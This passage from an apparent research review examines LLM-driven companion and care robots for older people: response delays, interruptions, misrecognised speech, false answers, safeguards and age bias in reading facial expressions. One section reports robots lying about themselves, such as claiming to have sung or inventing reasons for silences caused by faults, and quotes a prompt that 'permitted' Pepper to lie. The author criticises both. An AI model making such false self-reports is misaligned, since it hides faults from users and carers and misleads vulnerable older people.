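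So the second version of the robot was probably much better than the first. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the LLM, because the developers changed other things at the same time. Blavette and colleagues list a clearer transcript display and faster vision software. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues add some bug fixes and, more importantly, speech recognition that the team had fine-tuned (trained further on suitable data). They credit the improvement to the speech recognition and the LLM together.

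Addlesee and colleagues also tested the dialogue system separately, with 100 questions about things it was supposed to know. The error rate fell from 29.2% with the old software to 11.5% with the new, and differences between patients cannot explain that drop. But the old software answered about 70% of these questions correctly and succeeded in only 25% of its exchanges with patients, so most of its failures at the hospital must have had some cause other than gaps in its answers to expected questions. It may have misheard people, in which case better speech recognition explains much of the improvement, or they may have said things its designers had not planned for, which is where an LLM helps most. One patient in the first wave pointed out that the robot hadn't answered even though the transcript on the screen was correct, so speech recognition was not the problem in at least that exchange.

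The researchers could also have replayed the recorded questions through each combination of old and new speech recognition with old and new dialogue software. This would show which change enabled the robot to answer which previously failed questions, though it would not reproduce a whole conversation.

These error rates describe one system in 2023. Its model, Vicuna-13B, is far behind current models and was behind the best of its own time. Addlesee and colleagues gave several LLMs passages about invented hospitals and asked 50 questions about them. With the prompt the team later used in the robot, Vicuna answered 74% correctly and GPT-4 answered 98%. A care home considering a robot with a newer dialogue system can expect fewer wrong answers, but it should not expect a better model to fix frozen screens and lost sound, which were about as common after the change as before.

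### Ratings from patients and carers

After the conversation, patients rated the robot on two questionnaires. The average score on the System Usability Scale rose from 40.0 out of 100 without the LLM to 60.4 with it, or from "poor" to between "OK" and "good" by the guidelines the researchers used. Usability scores for the LLM version ranged from 2.5 to 92.5. The average on the Acceptability E-Scale rose from 12.8 to 20.8 out of 30, still well below the usual threshold of 25.81 for high acceptability.

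The companion study, *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), followed the robot for longer and included informal carers, meaning the patients' relatives and friends. It collected ratings from 65 patients and 32 carers, and added a third wave in spring 2024 after another round of upgrades. Each wave again involved different people.

| Average rating | Wave 1: rule-based (14 people) | Wave 2: LLM (43) | Wave 3: refined LLM version (40) |
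|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability E-Scale (6–30) | 15.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 47.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 |

The carers' ratings did not differ significantly from the patients'. Acceptability rose significantly when the developers added the LLM, but not much afterwards. Usability also rose between the first two waves, but the rise was not statistically significant, perhaps because the first wave had only 14 people. It rose more, and significantly, between the second and third waves, although the robot already used an LLM in the second. Between those waves, the developers improved the system's stability, its speech recognition and its instructions to the model, added head movements, and put a sign on the screen to show when a conversation starts and ends.

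Qiu and colleagues count the study among the clearest evidence that adding an LLM improves users' experience, and they give the scores from the first and last waves, 47.9 and 69.3. But more than half of that increase came after the LLM was already in place, so much of the improvement in ARI's ease of use seems to have come from ordinary engineering.

Even the third version scored below the researchers' thresholds for a marketable product, which were 25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability. One carer complained that the robot answered every question by sending her to reception. Another had to rephrase questions in ways that felt unnatural. One patient, however, preferred the robot's answers to the receptionists'. A carer in the second wave said that it did the job, "but a good signpost could do it too". This is a reasonable challenge, and the project did not compare the robot with a signpost,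 a leaflet or a receptionist.

These ratings also do not independently confirm the results from the 28 patients, since the two studies came from the same project and seem to share many participants. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report similar figures for the first two waves, again from an overlapping group. In their analysis, the rise in acceptability was significant among patients but not among their companions.

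### Better answers, same engagement

The two coders rated verbal, physical and emotional engagement in each exchange from 1 to 5. For verbal engagement, 1 meant persistent silence or hostile remarks, and 5 meant fluent conversation with personal anecdotes. The physical scale ran from leaning away with crossed arms to copying the robot's gestures or touching it, and the emotional scale ran from anger or disgust to laughter and an animated face. The coders left out the emotional rating in 28 exchanges because surgical masks hid too much of the face. They discussed disagreements, and a third researcher decided the cases they couldn't settle.

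Average verbal engagement fell from 3.64 with the rule-based version to 3.47 with the LLM. Physical engagement hardly changed, going from 3.03 to 2.99. Emotional engagement rose from 2.92 to 3.33, which narrowly missed statistical significance. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, so it does not show that engagement stayed the same. But none of these ratings changed nearly as much as the success rate, which tripled.

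Part of the explanation is that people don't need to be very engaged to get what they want. Someone who asks where the toilet is, hears that it is at the end of the corridor and leaves has had a successful exchange. She would probably get a 3 for speech, because her words were brief and functional, and a 3 for emotion, because her face was neutral. A robot that answers practical questions well may produce many exchanges like this.

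The robot's failures can also raise engagement ratings. Some patients laughed at its mistakes, and laughter counts as strong involvement on the emotional engagement scale, whatever its cause. People also talk more when they have to repeat and explain themselves. Blavette and colleagues found that patients with higher verbal engagement tended to find the robot less acceptable (r = −0.27), and they suggest that some of this talk was an effort to repair misunderstandings. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each patient rated the robot's acceptability once, and the reported p-value of .002 is consistent with an analysis that repeated that rating for every exchange. With 28 independent people, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about .16.

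Time spent in conversation is a cruder measure of engagement, and it gives a different result. Patients averaged 3.6 exchanges with the rule-based version and 5.2 with the LLM, and the average exchange lengthened from 40 to 58 seconds. Total conversation time per patient therefore doubled, from about two and a half minutes to five. Some of the extra time may come from the robot talking for longer, and five minutes with an unfamiliar machine, while a researcher watches, isn't enough to show whether anyone would go back to it the next week.

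A hospital robot that works well may have duller conversations than one that keeps getting things wrong. SPRING's developers hoped to provide some distraction from a stressful day, but the published results don't measure stress or whether patients got to their appointments more easily.

### "Am I speaking loud enough?"

Many patients joked about the robot's failures during the tests. One asked whether it had blocked ears, another told it to wake up, and a third laughed that they were going round in circles. One patient compared it with early voice dictation software, which had also produced nonsense. Some of those who laughed at first grew impatient as the robot repeated itself.

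Others wondered if they were at fault, asking whether they were speaking loudly or fast enough or whether their mask was the problem. One mentioned their own poor hearing. They may sometimes have been partly right, but speaking louder would not have solved two other problems: ARI did not listen while it was speaking, and the rule-based version often had no suitable reply even to words it had transcribed correctly.

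Blavette and colleagues noticed the same self-blame in the companion study and connect it with automation bias, a tendency to overestimate what automated systems can do. When testing a care robot, a patient who thinks her hearing is the problem may rate the robot higher than it deserves. Outside a study, she may stop using it without telling anyone that it is faulty. Staff who rely on complaints would then overestimate how well the robot works, and they would hear least from people who already doubt their own hearing or memory.

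In the tests, several patients who got stuck asked the researcher what sort of questions the robot could answer, whether they were supposed to talk to it, and whether they had to start again from the beginning. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues interviewed participants about the mistakes a hospital robot might make and found moderate concern, along with some relief that people were supervising it. A robot alone in a waiting room would have to help patients who got stuck. Blavette and colleagues recommend that the robot introduce itself and explain what it can do, and that hospitals hand out leaflets with sample questions. It would also help if the robot distinguished "I didn't hear you" from "I don't know", since only the first is a reason for the patient to speak louder.

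## Conversation with language-model robots: delay, turn-taking and wrong answers

Robots that use a large language model can reply to almost anything an older person says, but they often take several seconds to reply and sometimes interrupt the person. Some of their replies are also false. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 measure the delays and interruptions fairly well, but the false replies much less well.

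### A Pepper that keeps notes

*Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction* (Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme, 2025) describes a Pepper robot that runs on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and stores notes on the people it talks to. The team, at Ghent University in Belgium, built it to keep isolated older people company.

At the end of each conversation, the software prompts the LLM to summarise what the person talked about and what they like. It adds the summary to an encrypted profile and includes that profile in the model's instructions next time. If someone mentions a cat called Aslan on Monday, the robot can ask after Aslan on Thursday. The model itself learns nothing between visits. About a third of the younger testers said this memory made the conversation feel more personal. But users can't see or correct the profile, so a mistake in one summary could recur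 in every later conversation.

The team first tested the robot with 43 adults aged 25 to 35. The robot took an average of 8.96 seconds to reply, and the interruption rate was 40%. About 85% of the participants wanted faster replies.

The developers then changed the software to pass the reply to the text-to-speech system sentence by sentence, so Pepper can start talking before the LLM has finished generating the reply. They also instructed the model to give shorter answers and set the silence timeout separately for each person, typically at about 1.8 seconds. The software sends the person's words to the LLM after about 0.8 seconds of silence, before the timeout ends. If the person starts talking again, it discards the reply and goes back to listening.

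Seven Dutch speakers aged 73 to 88 each had two conversations with the revised robot, mostly in their own homes. The average delay over the 14 sessions was about 6.9 seconds. This was two seconds shorter than in the earlier test, although the two groups differed in age and language as well as software. The wait was still long, and some people hesitated or repeated themselves during it.

The older group complained less than the younger one. One participant said a slower pace was understandable in a robot. This may be real tolerance, but some of it may be politeness, because the team recruited the participants through informal contacts and a researcher was present during the conversations.

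Interruptions fell more convincingly, from an average rate of about 17% in the first conversation to 8% in the second, with a drop for all seven people. The overall average was 13%. The robot had the same software both times, so the participants were probably learning how to talk to it, for example by waiting until its eyes turned blue to show that it was listening. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues write that several sessions had no interruptions, but their session-by-session figures show only one such session.

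### Where the seconds go

Each step from microphone to loudspeaker has to wait for the one before it, and the words usually also have to travel over the internet to the LLM and back.

Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025), in *Between reality and delusion*, timed some of these steps. Their robot was Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, and in March 2023 it chatted in Swedish with 28 people aged 65 and over at a university in Stockholm. The software waited for 1.8 seconds of silence before it ended a turn. Speech recognition then added less than a millisecond, presumably because it had been transcribing while the person spoke. GPT-3.5 took 2.4 seconds on average to return a reply. So the delay before Furhat could say anything was at least:

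1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 seconds

More than 40% of this delay was deliberate waiting, which a faster model would not remove. The rest seems to have come mostly from OpenAI's servers. The software sent the model the whole conversation at every turn, so its input grew about fourfold between the first reply and the last, but the replies did not get slower.

*Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people* describes a similar project with a small tabletop robot called Sota and a newer model, GPT-4o. The developers switched to streaming speech recognition, changed the text-to-speech system and simplified the turn-taking signals, and the typical delay halved.

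| Robot and model | Users | Delay before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, first version (GPT-3.5) | 43 people aged 25–35 | 9.0 s (mean) |
| Pepper, revised version (GPT-3.5) | 7 people aged 73–88 | 6.9 s (mean) |
| Furhat (GPT-3.5) | 28 people aged 65 and over | At least 4.2 s (mean) |
| Sota, before the changes (GPT-4o) | 17 older people | 9.8 s (median) |
| Sota, after the changes (GPT-4o) | The same 17 people | 4.7 s (median) |

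The teams may have measured delay from different starting points, so small differences between the robots mean little. But all the delays are well above the one to two seconds that Studerus and colleagues cite as acceptable in conversation.

The chain also loses the person's tone of voice, because "I'm fine" produces the same transcript whether a resident says it cheerfully or through tears. The text-to-speech system reads out the reply without any information about how the person sounded. Developers can add markup to make the robot's voice softer or slower, but they have to write rules for when to do so.

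The speech-to-speech model in Studerus and colleagues' Pepper framework can respond to a tearful voice by adjusting its intonation and pace to match. Users can also switch languages mid-conversation without anyone changing a setting.

Function calls connect this model to the rest of the robot. If someone asks what is on the ceiling, the model calls a function that turns Pepper's gaze upwards, then one that takes a picture, and then answers. If someone touches Pepper's right hand, the software sends the model a short message about it, and the model can respond. These connections make the robot more capable but not necessarily faster, because the model has to wait for any function result it needs.

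Studerus and colleagues report delays of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for earlier LLM robots, with the first Ghent Pepper the slowest. They don't report a measured delay for their own system, so the paper doesn't show how much time the shorter chain saves. The system also depends on an outside company's servers, so the delay will vary with the building's internet connection. Running everything on site avoids this problem, but Blavette and colleagues note that on-site speech recognition is usually less accurate.

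### A pause mistaken for the end of a turn

Before the Swedish conversations, Irfan and colleagues tried Furhat with six older people in English, which was not their first language. The silence timeout was then 1.2 seconds. In one exchange, a single pause was enough to spoil the conversation.

Furhat asked a woman what kind of books she liked. She began "I... am..." and stopped to think. After 1.2 seconds of silence, the software ended her turn and stopped recording, so it missed her saying that she liked literature. The LLM had to reply to a fragment with no answer in it. While she was adding the word "fiction", Furhat began to talk over her, saying it didn't understand what she meant by "locks". She had never used that word. The speech recognition had produced it by mistake earlier in the conversation, and the LLM returned to it because it had no answer to respond to.

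She had answered the question properly. If her pause was shorter than 1.8 seconds, the timeout used in the later study would have kept the exchange from failing, but she would have had to wait an extra 0.6 seconds after everything else she said.

The long delay also causes interruptions. A man waited 3.5 seconds for a reply about his work with sign language, assumed he was expected to say more, and started another sentence just as the robot began to speak. The robot did not pick up the new sentence, so he had to repeat it. If developers lengthen the timeout to avoid cutting people off, the longer silence tempts people to start speaking again.

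Furhat interrupted people an average of 14 times in about nine minutes in the English sessions, and about three times in seven minutes in the Swedish sessions. Irfan and colleagues credit the drop to a new red light that came on when the robot stopped listening and to having the robot look away while the LLM was processing. These signals probably helped, but the researchers had also lengthened the timeout and let people speak their own language, which must have removed many pauses to search for a word.

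People often look away when they pause to think, and one participant pointed out that this made the light signal easy to miss.

Furhat interrupted people in 24 of the 28 Swedish conversations, yet 71% of participants agreed afterwards that it had not interrupted them. The count of interruptions is rough because the two video coders often disagreed about what had gone wrong, and the researchers used the more experienced coder's version. Even so, the questionnaire alone would have suggested that turn-taking was mostly fine.

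### Misheard words

Cohn and colleagues reported much higher word error rates for people with dementia, but their participants were reading commands aloud. The robot studies give figures from real conversation, and these vary widely.

In Stockholm, Google's speech recognition had an error rate of 0.35 with the 28 older Swedes. This somewhat overstates its mistakes, since it includes words that people said while the robot wasn't listening. Earlier research found a rate of 0.41 for the same service on other Swedish conversations, so older voices may not have been the main difficulty. In Ghent, Microsoft's service transcribed the older group with 90.6% accuracy and the younger group with 85.4%. The older group all spoke Dutch, while the younger group spoke in many languages and accents, including Hindi, Chinese and several kinds of Spanish. With the Sota robot, the share of spoken words missing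 from the transcript fell from 37% to 7% after the developers changed the software.

A recognition rate for "older people" is not very informative by itself, because the language, the microphone and the way the software decides when to listen can all matter as much as age. The Stockholm and Ghent teams did not set out to test people with dementia, and a care home would be unwise to assume that their results apply to residents with dementia.

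In Stockholm, speech recognition got about a third of the words wrong or missed them, but this visibly derailed only four of the 28 conversations, because an LLM can often infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. It can also infer the wrong meaning without anyone noticing. Suppose a resident says "I have not taken my tablets" and the software misses the word "not". That is one error in six words, a fairly good rate for an older speaker, but the LLM receives a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A rule-based robot might fail in the same way, but a keyword system that asked the resident to confirm would give her a chance to correct the error.

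### Eighty-four requests out of ninety

The Stockholm and Ghent robots were for chatting. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) tested whether an LLM could turn speech into the right action. The wheeled robot, built at a university in Taiwan, uses a speech-to-speech version of GPT-4o. The model can choose from only five actions: follow the person, go to a room, alert staff, retrieve an item, or stop. It can send the robot only to rooms marked on the map, and the software blocks invalid choices and asks the person to clarify.

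The test used nine instructions, each spoken ten times. A trial succeeded only if the robot chose the right action and physically carried it out. The LLM system succeeded in 84 of the 90 trials, and a keyword-matching system succeeded in 44.

| Kind of request | Example | Keyword system | LLM system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Take me to the restroom." | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Indirect | "I'm thirsty." | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
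| Changed or extended | "Actually, go to the nurse station instead." | 14 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The keyword system was at least as good when people said exactly what they wanted. Most of the gap comes from four instructions, including "I'm thirsty" and "My leg hurts", on which the keyword system failed all ten times. Without those four, the scores would be 48 and 44 out of 50, so the gap depends heavily on which sentences the researchers chose. Their choice was reasonable, since people say "I'm thirsty" when they want a drink. But the LLM would add much less in a building where residents mostly give direct commands.

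Liu and colleagues also don't describe who spoke in the 90 trials, which took place in a simulated care facility. Ten adults aged 20 to 30 rated the robot in a separate part of the study. A wireless microphone picked up the speech, which makes recognition easier than it would be for a robot picking up speech from across a lounge with the television on. The trials show that the model can interpret these nine requests, but they provide little evidence about whether the robot would hear them from a resident with a weak voice.

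Liu and colleagues attribute the six remaining errors to ambiguous wording, which led the model to choose a plausible action that didn't fit the care protocol. Three of the six occurred in trials where the person said "I feel dizzy" and the robot was supposed to alert a nurse. They don't report whether the alert was what failed, or what the robot did instead. If it fetched a glass of water, for example, the response would have been plausible, but no nurse would have known that the person was dizzy.

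One of the successes is also worrying. In ten of the trials, the person said they felt dizzy and then asked for their heart medicine. The robot passed if it alerted the nurse and then went to the medication room for the medicine, which it did eight times. But some heart medicines can cause dizziness, so a nurse might well want to see the resident before they take another dose. Nurses designing the test would probably have counted an unsupervised trip to the medication room as a failure.

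### London and Osaka

Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, asked older people what they thought of a talking robot after using it. In London, 17 people living in the community tried it in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment took it home for a week and then gave interviews. The study examined whether people found the robot acceptable and did not test whether it reduced loneliness.

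Participants in both countries saw value in such a robot for lonely older people. They complained mostly that it was slow to reply and that it was hard to know whose turn it was to speak. They also found limits to how well it understood them and how deep the conversation could go. At home, people wanted more control over it. Some worried about where their data went and about robots replacing human visitors.

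The Osaka interviews are the more valuable half, since a week at home gives people time to get bored or annoyed. But the researchers built their list of themes from the larger London group and then fitted the Osaka comments into it. This method could easily miss a problem that appears only on the fourth day, or only for someone with memory difficulties.

The Sota project addressed the same complaints and fixed some of them. It also involved 17 older people, possibly the same ones as in London, so the two studies may not be independent. After the delay was halved, the average usability score rose from 56.2 to 66.9 out of 100. Some of that rise may come from practice, because everyone was using the robot for the second time and there was no comparison group. Participants said the conversation was smoother, but they still found it superficial and felt only modest companionship. Speed and depth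 of conversation seem to be separate problems, and engineers have made more progress on speed.

In Stockholm, the shallow talk came partly from the robot's instructions. Irfan and colleagues first instructed the LLM to find out about the person's interests, so the robot asked about favourite books, films and hobbies, and often changed the subject after a question or two. Four of the six participants found this superficial. One woman, who wanted to discuss a Nobel laureate, said she would be annoyed to have "such an idiot robot" at home. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to describe an empathetic friend who asks about memories and family. In the next study, about 70% of the talk was still informal chat, only 9% was more personal, and the average topic lasted 50 seconds.

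This isn't entirely due to the robot, since most people don't discuss their deepest feelings with a stranger in the first seven minutes, especially in a university building with researchers nearby. A fairer test would last for months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review, describes a trial in which eight people with early-stage dementia used a GPT-4 conversation program for about a month. They liked its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful engagement. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer, but five cases without a comparison group can't show whether the robot helped.

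### Sunny weather in a snowstorm

Irfan and colleagues found false or outdated statements in 11 of their 28 Swedish conversations, with up to three in a single conversation. Furhat gave wrong information about a restaurant, a bus timetable and an opera, and reported sunny weather during a snowstorm. No such errors appeared in the earlier English sessions, probably because nobody asked for practical information. The error rate therefore depends on what people ask, so a robot that only chats about hobbies will seem more truthful than one that people ask about bus times.

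Most participants could check the robot's weather reports by looking out of the window, but other mistakes were harder to catch. One person knew when a television series had been made, but began to doubt their own memory when the robot gave a different date. Some ARI patients similarly blamed their hearing for the robot's failures. A confident wrong answer could be much more upsetting for someone recently diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment than for a healthy volunteer.

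GPT-3.5's training data ended in June 2021, and this robot could not look anything up. A robot like the 2026 Pepper can check the weather and search the web, so it should make far fewer errors about buses and snowstorms. Current models are also far better than GPT-3.5. The 11 in 28 figure is evidence that older users encounter false answers and sometimes believe them, but it is not a good estimate of how often a new robot would give one.

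A web search does not help when the robot makes a false statement about itself. When a participant in Stockholm asked Furhat to sing, it read out the lyrics, and when he objected, it said it had sung the song. At other times a software fault left it silent. When people asked about the silence, it told one that it had been looking up the weather and another that it had been lost in thought about their beautiful boat. Irfan and colleagues call these explanations good repairs. They kept the conversation going, but they were untrue and hid the fault from the person affected.

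When Pinto-Bernal and colleagues in Ghent tested Pepper, some of the younger testers disliked it when the robot broke off to say that it was an AI and had no feelings, so the developers added an instruction that Pepper was "permitted to lie" as long as it did not reveal that it was an AI language model. This was meant only to prevent these interruptions, but read literally, it allows Pepper to lie about anything. The team doesn't report checking whether the instruction made other false statements more common, and no robot that might be asked about medicines should have it.

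Developers use several safeguards against bad answers. According to Qiu and colleagues, a common one is to instruct the model not to give medical advice. This is easy to do, but it works only as far as the model follows the instruction. A stricter method is to let the LLM speak only in certain parts of the conversation. *Reflective dialogues with a humanoid robot integrated with an LLM* (Browne and colleagues, 2024) describes this method in Nao, a small humanoid that coached seven older people in their homes for one to two weeks. A rule-based system ran most of the conversation, and GPT-3.5 replied freely only when people chose to reflect on an open question. For factual content, the software searched a set of approved documents and the model restated the results in plain words.

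The drawback was that the robot often failed to understand. Qiu and colleagues report that 47% of the logged inputs ended in a fallback reply because the software found no confident match. A robot that says it hasn't understood is safer than one that guesses, but few people will keep talking to it if this happens nearly half the time.

Another safeguard is to leave decisions to a trained person. Qiu and colleagues describe a voice assistant that asks older people about their symptoms and writes a summary for a clinician, without offering advice. The clinician can still be misled if the summary leaves something out. Restricting Liu and colleagues' robot to its five permitted actions stops the model from inventing others, but not from choosing the wrong one.

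It is hard to say how well these safeguards work. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies report how often the robot failed or nearly caused harm, how often a carer had to step in, or when a carer should. Some systems meant for dementia care had been tested only on invented patients, or on groups that excluded people with dementia. The errors counted in Stockholm came up by chance in casual conversation. Neither the Stockholm team nor the Ghent team asked the robot a fixed set of care questions and had a professional mark the answers.

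Such a test would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask the robot whether to take a missed tablet, or what to do after a fall, using twenty different wordings and the voices of people with and without dementia. A pharmacist or nurse could then grade the replies. Researchers would have to repeat the test fairly often, because many of these robots rely on a commercial model whose behaviour can change between versions.

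## What the camera adds: reading older faces and rooms

In *LLM enabled social robots*, Tahir, Ansari and colleagues (2025) took SoftBank's old claim that Pepper can read emotions and applied it to aged care. In their system, Pepper's camera captures an older person's face, a small external computer classifies the expression, and the robot uses an LLM to tailor its reply. They write that the results confirm that Pepper "can effectively deliver empathetic care". Their proof of concept shows that the parts work together, but not that older people feel better understood.

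For the camera to help, the person's face has to show what they feel, the software has to classify the expression correctly, and the robot's reply has to be better than the one it would have given without the camera.

### From a face to a reply

*Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (2022) describes, step by step, how Ryan, an American companion robot with an animated face, recognizes facial expressions. Ryan's webcam takes ten pictures a second. Software finds and crops the face in each picture, and a neural network labels the expression negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

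A single picture may catch a blink or a yawn, so the software averages the labels from the last three seconds and gives more weight to recent ones:

face score = Σ (i / 465) × vᵢ, for i = 1 to 30

Here vᵢ is the label of picture i, picture 30 is the latest, and 465 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 30. Another program scores the person's words from −1 to +1, and Ryan uses the average of the two scores:

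combined score = 0.5 × word score + 0.5 × face score

The developers treated face scores between −0.1 and +0.1 as neutral. If Ryan asks how playing cards makes someone feel, it says "I'm sorry to hear that!" after a negative response, asks "What makes you feel this way?" after a neutral one, and says the person seemed content after a positive one. The developers wrote these replies in advance. An LLM would generate its own, but a wrong label in its instructions could also lead to an unsuitable reply.

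### Do faces show what people feel?

Otaka, Osawa and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, showed three small robots to 29 nursing-home residents with an average age of 89. Commercial software scored the residents' expressions, and the residents rated their own feelings. The correlation between the software's scores and the residents' ratings was 0.21 for happiness, 0.14 for sadness and 0.06 for anger, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The face scores would therefore give a robot very little information about how residents said they felt.

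Otaka and colleagues suggest that the software may detect feelings that a rating scale misses. This is possible, since people with dementia may find such scales difficult. But the software's results would also correlate weakly with the scale if the software was wrong, and the study had no third measure to test which explanation is right.

Ryan's results give more reason to doubt the software. It labelled between 34% and 51% of users' expressions negative, depending on the group and the version of the robot. Yet the same users rated their own mood at a median of 7 out of 10 before a session and 9 afterwards. It seems more likely that the software mistook concentration or a resting face for unhappiness than that users were unhappy for much of a conversation that improved their mood.

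*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues, 2025) reports the same error. The study ran expression-recognition software on recordings of 78 people aged 65 and over talking to a virtual coach. The software mostly agreed with human coders about happiness, but it often labelled neutral faces sad and tended to label pensive faces sad or neutral. Someone trying to remember a name may well look pensive, and a robot that offered sympathy then would interrupt them.

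Software can also overestimate how happy someone is. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), it labelled one participant happy 98% of the time during a conversation with a robot. People often smile out of politeness, and those smiles are hard to distinguish from happy ones on camera.

### How much accuracy falls with age

Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five openly available models that recognize facial expressions on posed studio photographs of 171 adults. Every model was 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. The best model's accuracy was 92.0% for the younger group and 78.2% for the older group.

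Human raters also did worse on older faces, by 8.6 points. But each model's errors were concentrated in particular expressions, depending on the internet photographs it was trained on. The table shows how accuracy changed from young to older faces for models trained on two common photo collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB.

| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
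| Neutral | −60.7 points | −9.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

Errors on neutral faces are the most worrying for a companion robot, because its camera will mostly see faces at rest. The AffectNet models labelled 62% of older adults' neutral faces as sad or angry. Ryan's developers also trained its network on AffectNet, but they then trained it further on 44,000 pictures of people over 50, which may have reduced the problem.

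Suppose Ryan asks a 75-year-old woman how playing cards makes her feel. She says "I play on Tuesdays", which gets a word score of 0, and her face is at rest. If the network wrongly labels all 30 pictures of her face negative, the combined score is −0.5 and Ryan says "I'm sorry to hear that!" If the same ±0.1 limits apply to the combined score, four wrong labels in the last four-tenths of a second would be enough to produce the same reply, because they would bring the score to −0.12.

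Cheerful words would not always prevent this. When a 91-year-old man told Ryan "I had fun", his words scored +0.75 and his face −0.37, so the combined score was still positive. If his face had received 30 negative labels, the combined score would have been −0.125, and Ryan would have offered him sympathy even though he had said he had fun.

Reducing the age gap may require fairly little retraining. Wang retrained only the final layer of each model, which turns visual features into a label. Training that layer on young faces left a gap of 11 to 21 points, while training it on older faces left a gap of 4 points or less. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, also improved accuracy on older faces by taking age into account during training.

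However, both studies tested older faces on the same photograph collection, FACES, as did the earlier study of four commercial systems that Wang cites. FACES contains posed studio photographs of only 57 older people, none over 80. Many care-home residents are over 80, and a robot's camera would capture them unposed and outside a studio.

When Wang cropped the photographs more loosely, the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young faces fell by 26 to 44 points, a much larger drop than age caused. A robot in a lounge also has to deal with bad light, turned heads and people who move while they talk.

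Tahir and colleagues used another photograph collection, FER-2013. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) found that it had the least demographic bias of four common collections, although the bias was still significant. This is mildly reassuring, but we cannot infer from it how accurately Pepper classifies an 85-year-old's face.

### Newer models

A new robot might well use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these models' accuracy on expressions changes with the age of the face. Even their general accuracy is disputed. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), only four of 20 models exceeded 60% overall. But Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, found that another benchmark had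 underestimated such models because its prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 it had not detected. With a better way of extracting the answers, the models went from below the level of agreement among experts to above it.

Some evidence suggests that age could still be a problem. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on predicting how pictures would make people feel. When the prompt described an older viewer instead of a young one, 16 of them predicted less pleasant feelings on average. For a set of sensitive but pleasant pictures, real older viewers gave higher ratings than younger ones, the opposite of what the models predicted. The pictures were not of faces, but a robot with a record that its user is 85 might similarly misjudge her as gloomy.

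The robot also could not reliably correct for age from images alone. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked four models to guess people's ages from images. For people aged 70 and over, the guesses were within five years of the correct age only 8% to 40% of the time. Care staff could enter the person's age instead.

### Illness and masks

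Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, so a person may look blank or sad while enjoying the conversation. A stroke can weaken one side of the face and make a smile lopsided. Otaka and colleagues' software partly addressed these problems by recording each person's resting face first and subtracting any emotion it seemed to show. This might help with a permanent droop or deep wrinkles, but it cannot detect a smile that the muscles no longer make. The studies above do not report separate accuracy figures for people with either condition.

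Dementia makes it harder to check the label, because the person may be unable to explain how they feel. Getting a usable picture can also be hard. The software detected no expressions in one of the 29 participants studied by Otaka and colleagues. After they excluded that person and one other clip, the software could analyse 81% of the remaining video frames. They filmed in a quiet room, with two cameras and a familiar member of staff.

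A mask hides the mouth, which current software relies on heavily. *Reading Smiles* (Mallol-Ragolta, Schuller and co-authors, 2025) found that ten vision-language models became less accurate when a person's teeth were not visible. This reliance on teeth could also cause errors with people who smile with their mouths closed or have lost their teeth.

Trained people also struggle to read emotion behind masks, so the coders in the Paris study of ARI left it unrated in 28 of the 130 exchanges (about 22%). Software that must choose between positive, neutral and negative will pick one even when the emotion is unclear, so designers need to add an "unknown" option and have the robot rely on the person's words when it can't read their face.

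The robot could look at gestures instead, but this has its own bias, which would tend to make the robot miss distress. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three Gemini models identified 85% of positive gestures, more than people did, but only 59% of negative ones, compared with 77% for people.

### Speakers, objects and falls

The camera may be more useful for gathering practical information than for reading emotions. A robot can use microphones to estimate where a voice is coming from, and the camera to check whose face is there and whether the lips are moving. In a lounge, this could stop it from responding to speech from the television. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023), a review, describes a robot that took drinks orders from several people and a Pepper that found restaurant customers again after they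 had moved. Neither example shows how well this works among residents who sit close together and talk over each other.

*The World According to a Social Robot* (Sievers, 2026) tested object recognition with a Pepper that sent a vision-language model a recent picture along with each thing the person said. It recognised a bookshelf, a garden bench and the writing on a T-shirt. In the kitchen, it could not see what was on the stove because it kept its head turned towards the person's face. Once someone moved the pot into view, the robot recognised it. At a desk, it sometimes mistook a laptop for a tablet.

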